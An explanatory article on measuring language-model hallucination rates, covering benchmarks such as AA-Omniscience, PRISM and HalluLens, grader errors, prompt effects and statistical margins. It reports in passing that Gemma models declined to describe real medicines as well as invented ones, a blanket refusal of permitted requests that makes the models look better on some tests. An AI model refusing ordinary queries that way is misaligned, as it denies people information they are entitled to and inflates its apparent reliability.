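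The denominator of a hallucination rate is easy to get wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the index of 13 that the article also reports.

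A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate. On an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%. It probably declined almost every question it could not answer correctly, which may have been most of the test. That behaviour is honest and could be useful in a system that passes hard questions to a larger model or a search engine, but the model would be a poor choice for answering the questions itself.

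### The late-2026 version of AA-Omniscience

Version 1.1 of the test, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. It also renamed the index "Net Score". Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

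Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score of 67. The difference between those figures means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is those wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be several points higher or lower. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. A low rate alone doesn't show whether a model is strong and recognises the limits of its knowledge, or is weak and declines most questions.

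Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Because that rate is the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly rather than declines, a model can lose index points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 2,370 of the 3,000 questions right and 360 wrong, and declines 270, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's result. The test contributes 10.0 points to its Intelligence Index. If the model learned the answers to 100 of the questions it declined, and still got 360 wrong, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 68%. The test would then contribute only 9.8 points, even though the model's Net Score would rise from 67 to about 70.

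This case is unlikely in practice, because a model that learns more usually also corrects some of its errors. But the example is a good reason to combine right and wrong answers with a penalty, as the Net Score does, instead of adding two percentages with different denominators.

### Errors made by the grader

All these calculations assume that the grades are right. A judge model can miss a real error or reject a good answer. If *e* is the true error rate, *s* the share of real errors that the judge catches and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects, then

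measured rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

The table uses an invented judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good answers.

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 39.0% |
| 60% | 56.0% |

This judge is accurate enough for a hard test where models get 40% of the questions wrong, but it is almost useless on an easy test. If a model's true error rate is 1%, the measured rate is nearly 6%, and about 85% of the answers the judge rejects are correct. A model with twice as many errors looks only slightly worse.

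A designer can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers and using the labels to estimate *s* and *f*. Rearranging the formula gives *e* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). The correction fails if the judge treats models differently, for instance by accepting more errors from models that write confidently. In that case, the designer needs a labelled sample from each model.

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each grade and disagreed with the judge on 2 of the 300. They describe the check as informal, but it rules out a judge that is often wrong. A few grading mistakes matter little when models answer more than a third of the questions wrongly. Grading is also easy, because the judge only has to compare a short answer with a reference answer.

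Two judges can follow their instructions and still grade the same response differently, because their instructions differ. One AA-Omniscience question asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. In the example response, the model says it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet. AA-Omniscience's instructions classify this response as not attempted, because the model says it doesn't know. SimpleQA's instructions count a wrong statement as incorrect even when the model hedges, so they would probably classify this response as an error. A model that often adds a guess to "I don't know" would therefore have a lower error rate on AA-Omniscience.

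The judge's instructions can also be contradictory. Under the AA-Omniscience prompt, the judge should accept "100.2 million" when the right answer is "100 million", but in a later example, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the right answer is 28. A partially correct answer counts as a missed question but not as a hallucination, so the judge's grade for such an answer affects both accuracy and the hallucination rate.

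Artificial Analysis originally chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because its grades agreed with human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. The paper gives no figure for that agreement. Version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed much the same when it upgraded the judges in its Intelligence Index in August 2026. It attributes the rise to more robust grading, which suggests that the old judges had rejected some good answers. Scores published before and after such a change are not strictly comparable, even when the questions and models are the same.

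### Judging longer answers

Summaries are harder to grade than names or dates, because the judge has to compare many statements with a long source and there is no single right answer. To help with this, the judge model FaithJudge uses other human-labelled summaries of the same passage as examples. They show which mistakes models tend to make with that passage and how strict the human annotators were.

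This help is available only for passages that people have labelled, so the method is hard to extend to new material. The method also carries over the annotators' standards. If they marked a reasonable inference as a hallucination, the judge will probably do the same.

In Artificial Analysis's Harvey LAB-AA test, models write long legal documents, such as memos, from a set of case files. Two judges then check for hallucinations. The first flags statements that may be false and quotes the evidence. The second re-examines each flag, dismisses those it finds unjustified and decides how serious the rest are. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, while minor ones do not affect it.

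This way of counting makes sense for legal work, where one invented fact can make a document unusable. But the result depends heavily on how the judge separates serious errors from minor ones, and a longer document has more chances to fail. The check covers only the case files, so an invented court decision does not count as a hallucination, though it would in HalluHard, which checks whether cited legal cases exist. A model could do well on one of these legal tests and badly on the other without behaving differently.

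### Word overlap and answer length

Before judge models became common, researchers often graded an answer by counting the words it shared with a reference answer. Some still do, because the method takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score. A typical score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so identical texts score 1 and texts with no shared words score 0.

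Suppose the reference answer to the question about Marrowby's first public library is "It opened in 1911".

| Answer | Shared words | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911" | 4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "It opened in 1934" | 3 | 0.75 | No |
| "1911" | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| "Readers could first borrow books from the library in 1911" | 2 | 0.29 | Yes |

The false answer scores higher than two of the true ones. Counting every score below 0.3 as a hallucination would accept the wrong year and reject the long correct answer. The score falls as an answer gets longer, even if everything in it is true, because the extra words are not in the reference.

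Labelling answers by word overlap also distorts tests of hallucination detectors, which predict whether an answer is hallucinated. Researchers test a detector by comparing its predictions with labels. Word overlap tends to label long answers as hallucinated, so a detector that merely responds to length will appear to work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) criticises detector evaluations on these grounds and finds that simple rules based on answer length can rival much more complicated methods.

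A long answer can be a warning sign of errors, since a model asked to write more about one subject tends to make more of them. A designer can find out how much a hallucination detector adds by comparing it with a rule that uses only length, tested on the same answers. If the detector does no better, it has probably not learned anything about truth. The labels marking which answers contain errors should come from people, or from an automated judge that the designer has checked against people.

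### Detectors that use the prompt instead of the answer

A detector can also get good results from information that would not be available in real use. *PARALLAX* (2026) deals with detectors that exploit answers left in the prompt. Suppose a researcher tests whether a detector can identify a false date from a model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the prompt contains both the proposed answer "1934" and the reference answer "1911", those states will probably reflect the mismatch, and the detector only has to detect that the two dates differ. It will fail when a user asks the same question, because the prompt will not contain the right answer.

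A detector's reliance on a supplied passage is easy to overlook when the dataset includes one with each question. Comparing an answer with a passage is a legitimate way to test faithfulness, and a detector can reasonably use the passage if users will supply one too. But the result doesn't show that the detector can recognise false statements without a source. Running the detector again without the passage or reference answer would show how much it relied on them.

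Cues in the question can mislead in a similar way. Suppose half the questions in a test are about famous people and half about obscure ones, and a model hallucinates on 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. A detector that ignores the answers and flags every question about an obscure person would score 0.90 on the scale used for the medical-image detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

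A detector that rates answers only by how famous the person is could still be useful, for example for deciding when a chatbot should search the web. But it could not identify which of two answers about the same obscure person is true. To test whether a detector can do this, a designer can collect several answers to each question, some right and some wrong, and compare the detector's ratings only within the same question. The fame-based detector would give every answer to a question the same rating, so its score would fall from 0.90 to 0.5.

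## Comparing instruction-tuned models

A change to a test can shift every model's hallucination rate by about the same amount, leaving the gaps between models largely unchanged. It can also affect some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction between the test and the model. An interaction can widen a gap, close it or reverse the order of two models, so a ranking obtained with one set of instructions may not hold with another.

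### A ten-point lead that became one point

In a 2025 experiment, Le Jeune and colleagues told models to be concise and measured their hallucination resistance, the share of questions based on satire and misleading posts that a model passed. Dora charted each model's results, and That is all's repost of a Mashable article, *More concise chatbot responses tied to increase in hallucinations, study finds*, gives the figures for two of the models.

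| | Neutral prompts | Concise prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 64% | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | −11 points |
| Gemini's lead | 10 points | 1 point | −9 points |

If the concise prompts had lowered both scores by 11 points, Gemini would have scored 73% and kept its lead. A test with only neutral prompts would have shown that Gemini was clearly better at resisting misinformation, while a test with only concise prompts would have shown almost no difference. Both models were also among the three judges that voted on every answer, including their own. This may have raised their scores, but it probably does not explain why the gap changed.

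Whether a change affects two models equally can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose web search halves every model's error rate, so that one model goes from 20% to 10% and another from 10% to 5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the weaker model still makes twice as many errors. In the brevity experiment, the effects differ on both measures. Gemini's failure rate rose by 20 points, from 16% to 36%, which more than doubled it. GPT-4o's rose by 11 points, from 26% to 37%, an increase of about two-fifths. If a change reverses which model makes fewer errors, it affects the two models differently on any measure.

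Google and OpenAI have long since replaced both models. In December, Giskard (2025) reported that newer models resisted hallucination no better than models a year and a half older. That finding does not show whether brevity still affects some models more than others.

The text a test supplies can also change the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists three models' scores on the four parts of Google's FACTS suite.

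| Part of the suite | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Memory only | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Web search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Images | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score equally when answering from a supplied document, but Gemini leads by about 21 points when answering from memory. Claude trails Gemini by 46 points from memory but by only 11 with web search. Caution probably explains part of Claude's low score from memory, since the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most of the questions in Epoch AI's run of SimpleQA Verified. Differences in questions and grading between the document, memory and search parts may also contribute.

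A new version of a model can also improve more on some tasks than on others. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the web search part and 35% lower in the memory part.

### Knowledge, caution and obedience

Developers use different examples and priorities in instruction tuning, so the effect of a prompt instruction is likely to vary between models and can vary greatly. Told to be brief, one model may reply with a single word while another only drops its closing remarks. An instruction to use only the supplied passage may stop one model from answering from memory but have little effect on another.

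A model may have a low hallucination rate because it knows a lot, because it is cautious by default, or because it follows an instruction to be cautious. In the invented example below, three models answer 100 questions with and without the sentence "Say if you are unsure".

| Model | With the sentence | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 90 right, 0 declined, 10 wrong | 90 right, 0 declined, 10 wrong |
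| Cautious | 60 right, 30 declined, 10 wrong | 60 right, 30 declined, 10 wrong |
| Obedient | 60 right, 30 declined, 10 wrong | 63 right, 0 declined, 37 wrong |

With the sentence, all three models answer 10% of the questions wrongly. The designer can identify the knowledgeable model by its accuracy, but has to remove the sentence to tell the cautious model from the obedient one. A company that writes its own system prompt could use either, but someone who types a bare question into a chatbot would be much safer with the cautious model.

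Real models also differ in how reliably they follow instructions. For example, Hintsanen's instruction to abstain worked only sometimes with GPT-3.5 but every time with two other OpenAI models.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three small models from Mistral, Meta and Google on trivia questions and real search queries. They counted a model as having the knowledge to answer a question if it consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then reworded the prompts, without trying to trick the model, and looked for questions that it now got wrong.

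To check this classification, the researchers adjusted the models' internal states in a way that should help only if the model has already stored the right answer. The adjustment removed up to 22% of the errors on questions whose answers the models had stored, and less than 8% of the errors on the rest. The models also made different mistakes on facts that they had all stored. Two models with the same stored facts could therefore have different hallucination rates, and a new prompt could change which one hallucinates less.

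### Separating the sources of error

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the sources of error separately by collecting different questions for each. The test has 9,448 items in 65 tasks.

| Source of error | Examples of what the items contain | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Recent news, private information, invented people and things | 2,078 |
| Wrong knowledge | Common misconceptions, people or things that are easy to confuse | 1,933 |
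| Reasoning | Mathematics, computer code, summaries, inference from a supplied text | 2,995 |
| Instructions | Required lengths, languages and formats, forbidden words | 2,442 |

For questions with a fixed answer, the hallucination rate is the share that the model gets wrong. For open questions, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers convert the points lost into a percentage. An answer that scores 4 therefore counts as a fifth of a hallucination, so the combined rate is not the share of responses that contain a hallucination.

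Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. The table shows five of them, with the average of the four rates in the last column.

| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
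| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2% | 17.0% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 22.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest reasoning and instruction errors of all 24 models, but ranked 19th on missing knowledge. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, ranked second on missing knowledge, behind GPT-5.2, although it made far more reasoning errors than the leading models.

The overall ranking depends on giving the four sources equal weight. Many designers would leave out instruction errors, because an answer that contains a forbidden comma may still be true. They might also treat a failed mathematics problem as a different kind of mistake from an invented fact. If only the two knowledge rates count, Claude Opus 4.5 stays first, but Gemini 3 Pro drops from second to 14th.

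PRISM assigns a cause to each error based on the type of question, so the assigned cause may be wrong. A model that fails a mathematics problem may have understood the mathematics but ignored the required format. PRISM also counts a faulty summary as a reasoning error, even if the model added something false from memory. The four rates are therefore best read as scores on four kinds of task, which are still more informative than one combined rate.

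The choice of settings may also favour some models. Wu and colleagues chose the degree of randomness that worked best for a small DeepSeek model on questions with fixed answers and for GPT-4o on open ones, then used those settings for every model. This keeps the conditions identical, but it would disadvantage a model that works best with less randomness.

### Base models and their tuned versions

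The effect of instruction tuning is easiest to see by comparing a tuned model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, a study of 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions and FaithDial, in which a model must continue a conversation using supplied knowledge.

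The researchers graded the responses with nine measures, ranging from word overlap to a judge model, and tested whether the tuned versions scored differently from their base models. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 tests. The two exceptions were both on FaithDial, for measures of similarity in wording or meaning. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces hallucination, based mainly on the judge model and a classifier trained to spot unfaithful replies.

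This is good evidence that tuning has an effect, but a significance test does not show how large the effect is. The comparison also rests on only three of the study's model families, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, because the study lists Meta's OPT models only in their base form and Microsoft's Phi models only in their tuned form.

The results also depend on the grader. On five sets of responses that people had labelled, the judge model agreed with the labels best on average, scoring 0.74, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three sets of conversations that resembled its training material, but 0.49 and 0.53 on the other two.

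Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. These refusals scored well with the judge model and the classifier but badly on a measure of similarity to the supplied knowledge, because a refusal repeats little of that knowledge. Gemma could therefore appear to hallucinate less or more than another model, depending on the grading method.

Wu and colleagues made a smaller comparison of the base Llama 3.1 8B model, Meta's instruction-tuned version and a version trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each prompt included one example answer.

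| Source of error | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instructions | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

Instruction tuning lowered errors from wrong knowledge by about 4.5 points, and the other changes were small enough to be due to chance. Mathematics training improved results in mathematics but made everything else much worse. In the study's main results, however, the same instruction-tuned model's rate of wrong-knowledge errors is 25.5%, 13 points lower than in this comparison. The smaller comparison probably used a different selection of items, which seems to have affected the error rate more than the tuning did.

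Simhi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, like base models, sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly. They report such errors at rates of 9% to 43%.

A base model and its instruction-tuned version are hard to compare fairly because they need different prompts. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If the prompt is only "In what year did the town of Marrowby open its first public library?", the model may continue with more quiz questions, since questions often appear in lists. It does better when the prompt first gives a few questions with answers, because the natural continuation is then another answer. A tuned model is trained on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. Without those markers, it may perform worse than it does in a chatbot.

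If both models get the same prompt, its format may suit one better than the other. If each model gets its own best prompt, the result reflects what each can do, but the difference may come partly from the wording. Running both models with both prompts would show how much the format matters.

Choosing the best prompt can also inflate the score. Suppose a designer tries ten equally good prompts, and chance moves each score up or down by about 1 point. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. The designer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring the model on another. Both models also need the same number of prompt attempts, or the one given more attempts will look better.

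A base model has not been trained to follow an instruction to abstain, so a tuned model may decline more often without being any better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

### The same average from different answers

Changing the prompt can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its average score the same. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* calls this prompt multiplicity. On some tests, including the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between correct and incorrect depending on the prompt. Test designers often overlook the problem because overall accuracy barely changes.

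In this invented example, two models answer 1,000 questions with two prompts that mean the same thing.

| Result | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both prompts | 500 | 700 |
| Right only with prompt A | 200 | 0 |
| Right only with prompt B | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong with both prompts | 100 | 300 |

Both models have an accuracy of 70% with either prompt. But switching to prompt B changes the first model's result on 40% of the questions. It corrects 200 wrong answers and makes 200 correct ones wrong, so the accuracy stays the same. At this accuracy, switching prompts could change up to 60% of the results without affecting the average.

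The two models would need different remedies. A user could catch many of the first model's errors by asking twice in different words and comparing the answers. This check would miss the second model's errors, because that model gives the same wrong answers each time. The study on prompt multiplicity separates random errors from consistent ones for this reason. Simhi and colleagues found that models' confident errors on questions they could otherwise answer correctly were also unusually consistent across prompts.

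Single examples are therefore weak evidence about which model is better. If one chatbot gives the correct opening date for Marrowby's library and another does not, rewording the prompt slightly could reverse the result.

### The same questions every day

Answers can also change when the question stays the same. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of these questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the responses by hand against answers the charity had prepared.

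The five criteria were whether the chatbot's claims were accurate, whether it gave sources and admitted uncertainty, whether its information was current, whether its answers stayed the same over time and across different wordings of a question, and whether it treated political subjects fairly. Only the accuracy criterion is close to a hallucination rate.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped answering a question coherently.

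A daily test shows what a user might see on a given day, which a single run cannot do. It is less useful for finding the cause of a change, because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, its developer may have updated it overnight, or a web search may have found a different page. Running a fixed version of the model without search as a control would help separate these causes.

Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. If one chatbot has outdated information about voter ID, it may make the same mistake 70 times. The Open Data Institute (ODI) used a broader test, with more than 22,000 questions and answers that a program generated from British government web pages. It gave 11 models separate scores for accuracy, how often they abstained and how much they wrote, which makes it easier to tell a knowledgeable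 model from a cautious or brief one.

### How much difference chance can make

Even with a fixed prompt, a measured rate depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions wrong, the standard error of the rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the standard error. If a designer repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the measured rates would fall within that margin of the true rate.

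| Error rate | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 7,700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points | ±0.5 points |
| 20% | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points | ±0.9 points |
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.1 points |

The last two columns correspond roughly to the sizes of Vectara's old and new leaderboards. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions. The margin covers only chance in the selection of questions, not errors in the answer key or a grader that favours one model, and more questions would not correct either problem.

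The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but SimpleQA's repeated questions about Colombian municipalities are not, so the true margin is wider. The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero even though the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions can give a more precise result than comparing their separate rates. Suppose model A gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 70 wrong. If the models had answered different questions, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of 2.1 points, so it could be due to chance.

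But suppose they answered the same questions and both missed 40 of them. Those 40 questions do not help to separate the models. What matters is that A alone missed 10 and B alone missed 30. If *b* is the number that only A missed and *c* the number that only B missed, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The margin is now 1.2 points, so the 2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. How much the margin shrinks depends on how often the models miss the same questions. If they had missed only 5 in common, it would be 2.1 points again. An outsider can calculate this only if the developer publishes the result for each question, not just the two rates.

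Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a measured error rate that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always misses 10% of a set of questions, misses another 20% half the time and always gets the rest right. Its average error rate on that set is 20%.

| Design | Answers collected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
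| 100 questions, asked once | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 100 questions, asked ten times | 1,000 | ±6.6 points |
| 1,000 questions, asked once | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

New questions therefore improve an estimate of the general error rate much more than repeated ones do. Repetition is more useful when the answers to particular questions matter, as they do for Full Fact, which wants to know how reliably chatbots answer specific questions about voting or benefits.

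An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two models because it combines four rates, each with its own error. If the rates are similar and independent, measuring the interaction equally precisely takes about twice as many questions in each condition. In the brevity experiment, each model answered 430 neutral and 446 concise prompts. Treating the four scores as independent gives these margins:

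- Gemini's lead with neutral prompts was 10 points, plus or minus 5.4.
- Its lead with concise prompts was 1 point, plus or minus 6.3.
- The change in its lead was 9 points, plus or minus 8.3.

Gemini's lead with neutral prompts was probably real, but with concise prompts either model could have been ahead. The change in the lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error. A paired calculation might narrow that margin, because both models answered the same prompts, but accounting for related questions would widen it. Gemini's 20-point fall was also among the largest of the 17 models. With 136 pairs of models, a few pairs would show a sizeable change in the gap by chance alone. The change for these two models would probably be smaller in a second run on new questions.

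A statistically significant effect in one model but not in another also does not establish that the effect differs between them. Le Jeune and colleagues found a significant effect of brevity for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 but not for the original version. Their test results imply falls of roughly 8 points for the March version and 5 for the original. Chance could easily produce that 3-point difference, so the experiment does not show that brevity affected the two versions differently.

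## Principles for designing a factuality evaluation

Advice on designing factuality evaluations comes from official bodies' general guidance on testing language models and from researchers who build hallucination tests. The main official document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a draft that the US standards agency, NIST, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

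Three research teams have set requirements of their own. Bang and colleagues wanted HalluLens to resist leaks of its questions, resemble real use, give stable results that still separate models, and be reproducible. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, require seven properties:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally
- test labels that people have verified
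- long supporting documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions of the supplied text and unsupported additions to it
- answers from several models
- questions from several subjects

None of the 23 existing tests compared with this list had every property, so TRIVIA+ was built to have them all. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) standardises the whole procedure, from the prompts to the final score.

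TRIVIA+ and OpenHalDet test hallucination detectors, while HalluLens tests language models. This difference affects how much weight the finding about the 23 tests deserves. Chen and colleagues describe training labels with realistic mistakes as the largest gap, but someone who only wants to compare chatbots doesn't need training labels. The team considers natural hallucinations and human-verified labels essential, and several of the older tests have both.

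Together with the experiments on questions, context, length and grading, these sources support eight principles.

| Principle | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Say which ability the test measures | One rate mixes poor recall, poor reading and a habit of guessing |
| Fix what the model may draw on | The same true answer is correct in one test and a hallucination in another |
| Check that each question has an answer under those conditions, or deliberately has none | A question that makes no sense without its passage passes for a test of knowledge |
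| Allow abstention and score it | A model that always guesses looks better than one that admits ignorance |
| Vary length and wording on the same questions | A ranking depends on one phrase in the prompt |
| Check the grader against people | Grading mistakes look like hallucinations |
| Guard against leaked questions | A model repeats an answer key it saw in training |
| Report uncertainty, settings and full prompts | Chance looks like a difference between models, and nobody can repeat the test |

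### Defining the task and checking the questions

The Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, and to measure its components separately. HalluLens does this with separate tasks for short answers from memory, long answers from memory, invented subjects and supplied texts. OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets, including summaries, mathematics, computer code and requests to use software tools, and applies the label "hallucination" to failures in all of them. The shared label is convenient for comparing detectors, but it groups different kinds of failure, such as wrong sums and invented quotations.

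To check that questions had answers, Bang and colleagues had a language model write a question from one section of a Wikipedia page and then try to answer it from that section. If the model could not, it wrote another question. People checked 250 of the resulting question-answer pairs and found that 97.2% of the answers were correct.

For questions that should have no answer, the team combined parts of real names into new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". A program checked the animal and plant names against a database of more than 145,000 entries, and the medicine names against a list of about 250,000 products. Google's Gemma models declined to describe any of the invented medicines, but they also declined to describe real ones. Their apparently perfect result therefore reflected a general rule against medical topics. Including some real medicines in the test would have revealed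 this.

An answer key can also go out of date. Bang and colleagues reviewed a Llama model's answers that had been marked wrong on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and judged that over 200 of them, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. For example, according to the key, recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia. This was wrong for a time because Thailand decriminalised the drug after the test came out, though it has since reversed that decision.

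### Where the guidance neglects abstention

The Network's document has no advice on scoring "I don't know". Its glossary defines a refusal as a model declining a task because of safety restrictions. The document also suggests that evaluators measuring the upper limit of a model's ability may need to change the prompt to reduce refusals. In a factuality test, the same change could turn honest abstentions into guesses, as happened when researchers asked GPT-5-mini for its best guess.

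The gap exists partly because the document excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Measuring a hallucination rate is partly such a test, because the rate depends on how readily the model guesses. The document also doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. The US agency published a separate draft with a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

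HalluLens handles abstention best. For short questions, it reports the share of questions the model declines, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, and the share of all questions answered correctly. None of the seven properties behind TRIVIA+ covers abstention.

OpenHalDet uses a judge model to label each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, then excludes the abstentions. This makes sense for most questions, since a detector has little to detect in "I don't know". But some questions come from SQuAD2, which includes unanswerable ones. One of the worked examples given to the judge labels "I don't have enough data" as an abstention even though the accepted answer is "Unknown". If the judge follows that example, the exclusion removes most good responses to unanswerable questions but keeps the bad ones. A detector could then score well by recognising unanswerable questions,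 without examining the answers.

### One prompt or several

Li and colleagues tested every detector on the same generated answers, with the same labels and the same training and test split. Earlier studies used different models and datasets, so a higher score could have come from an easier test. Even under identical conditions, results varied with the task. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a detector called SAPLMA, which examines a model's internal states, scored 93 on requests to use tools and 67 on summaries, where 50 is no better than guessing.

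According to the Network, graders should apply the same rules to every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. The prompt has to stay the same if the aim is to see how models respond to one particular prompt.

None of these sources recommends varying both length and wording on the same questions. HalluLens comes closest, with ten phrasings for its questions about invented subjects and separate tests of short and long answers. But those two tests use different questions, so they cannot isolate the effect of length. A standard prompt makes a comparison fair but doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different prompt. The experiments with brief answers and reworded questions suggest that it often would not.

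The Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for first trials, 70% to 80% of the set for adjusting the prompt and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test, so that no question used to choose the prompt appears in the final test. With 500 questions, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the final test, and the result would have a margin of error of several percentage points. The Network adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. A factuality test with a simple prompt could reasonably reverse the proportions and keep most of the questions for the final test.

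### Checking the grader

The Network recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Bang and colleagues did this and found their judge model was right about abstention 96.7% of the time and correctness 95.6% of the time. Li and colleagues labelled all their data with GPT-4o-mini and acknowledge that people have not certified the labels.

Chen and colleagues show how misleading labels from a language model can be. They graded several detectors twice, once against those labels and once against labels from people. The table shows how often each detector agreed with each set of labels.

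| Detector | Labels from a language model | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model shown three examples | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| Judge model with an optimised prompt | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| Comparison of repeated answers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Small model trained on labelled answers | 68.5% | 72.7% |

The judge with three examples was far ahead when scored against the model's labels, but the method that compares repeated answers was slightly better against the human labels. This is probably because the model's labels seem to come from the same judge model that the first two detectors use, with a slightly different prompt, so the detectors and the labels shared many mistakes. A designer can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different developer than the system under test, but still needs human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong.

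Hallucinations written on request also make detection look easier than it is. A small model trained on labelled examples was right 99.6% of the time on HaluEval, a test whose false answers came from a chatbot told to write them, but only 72.7% of the time on the natural answers in TRIVIA+. About 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers contain hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 65% of the time.

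### Realism against control

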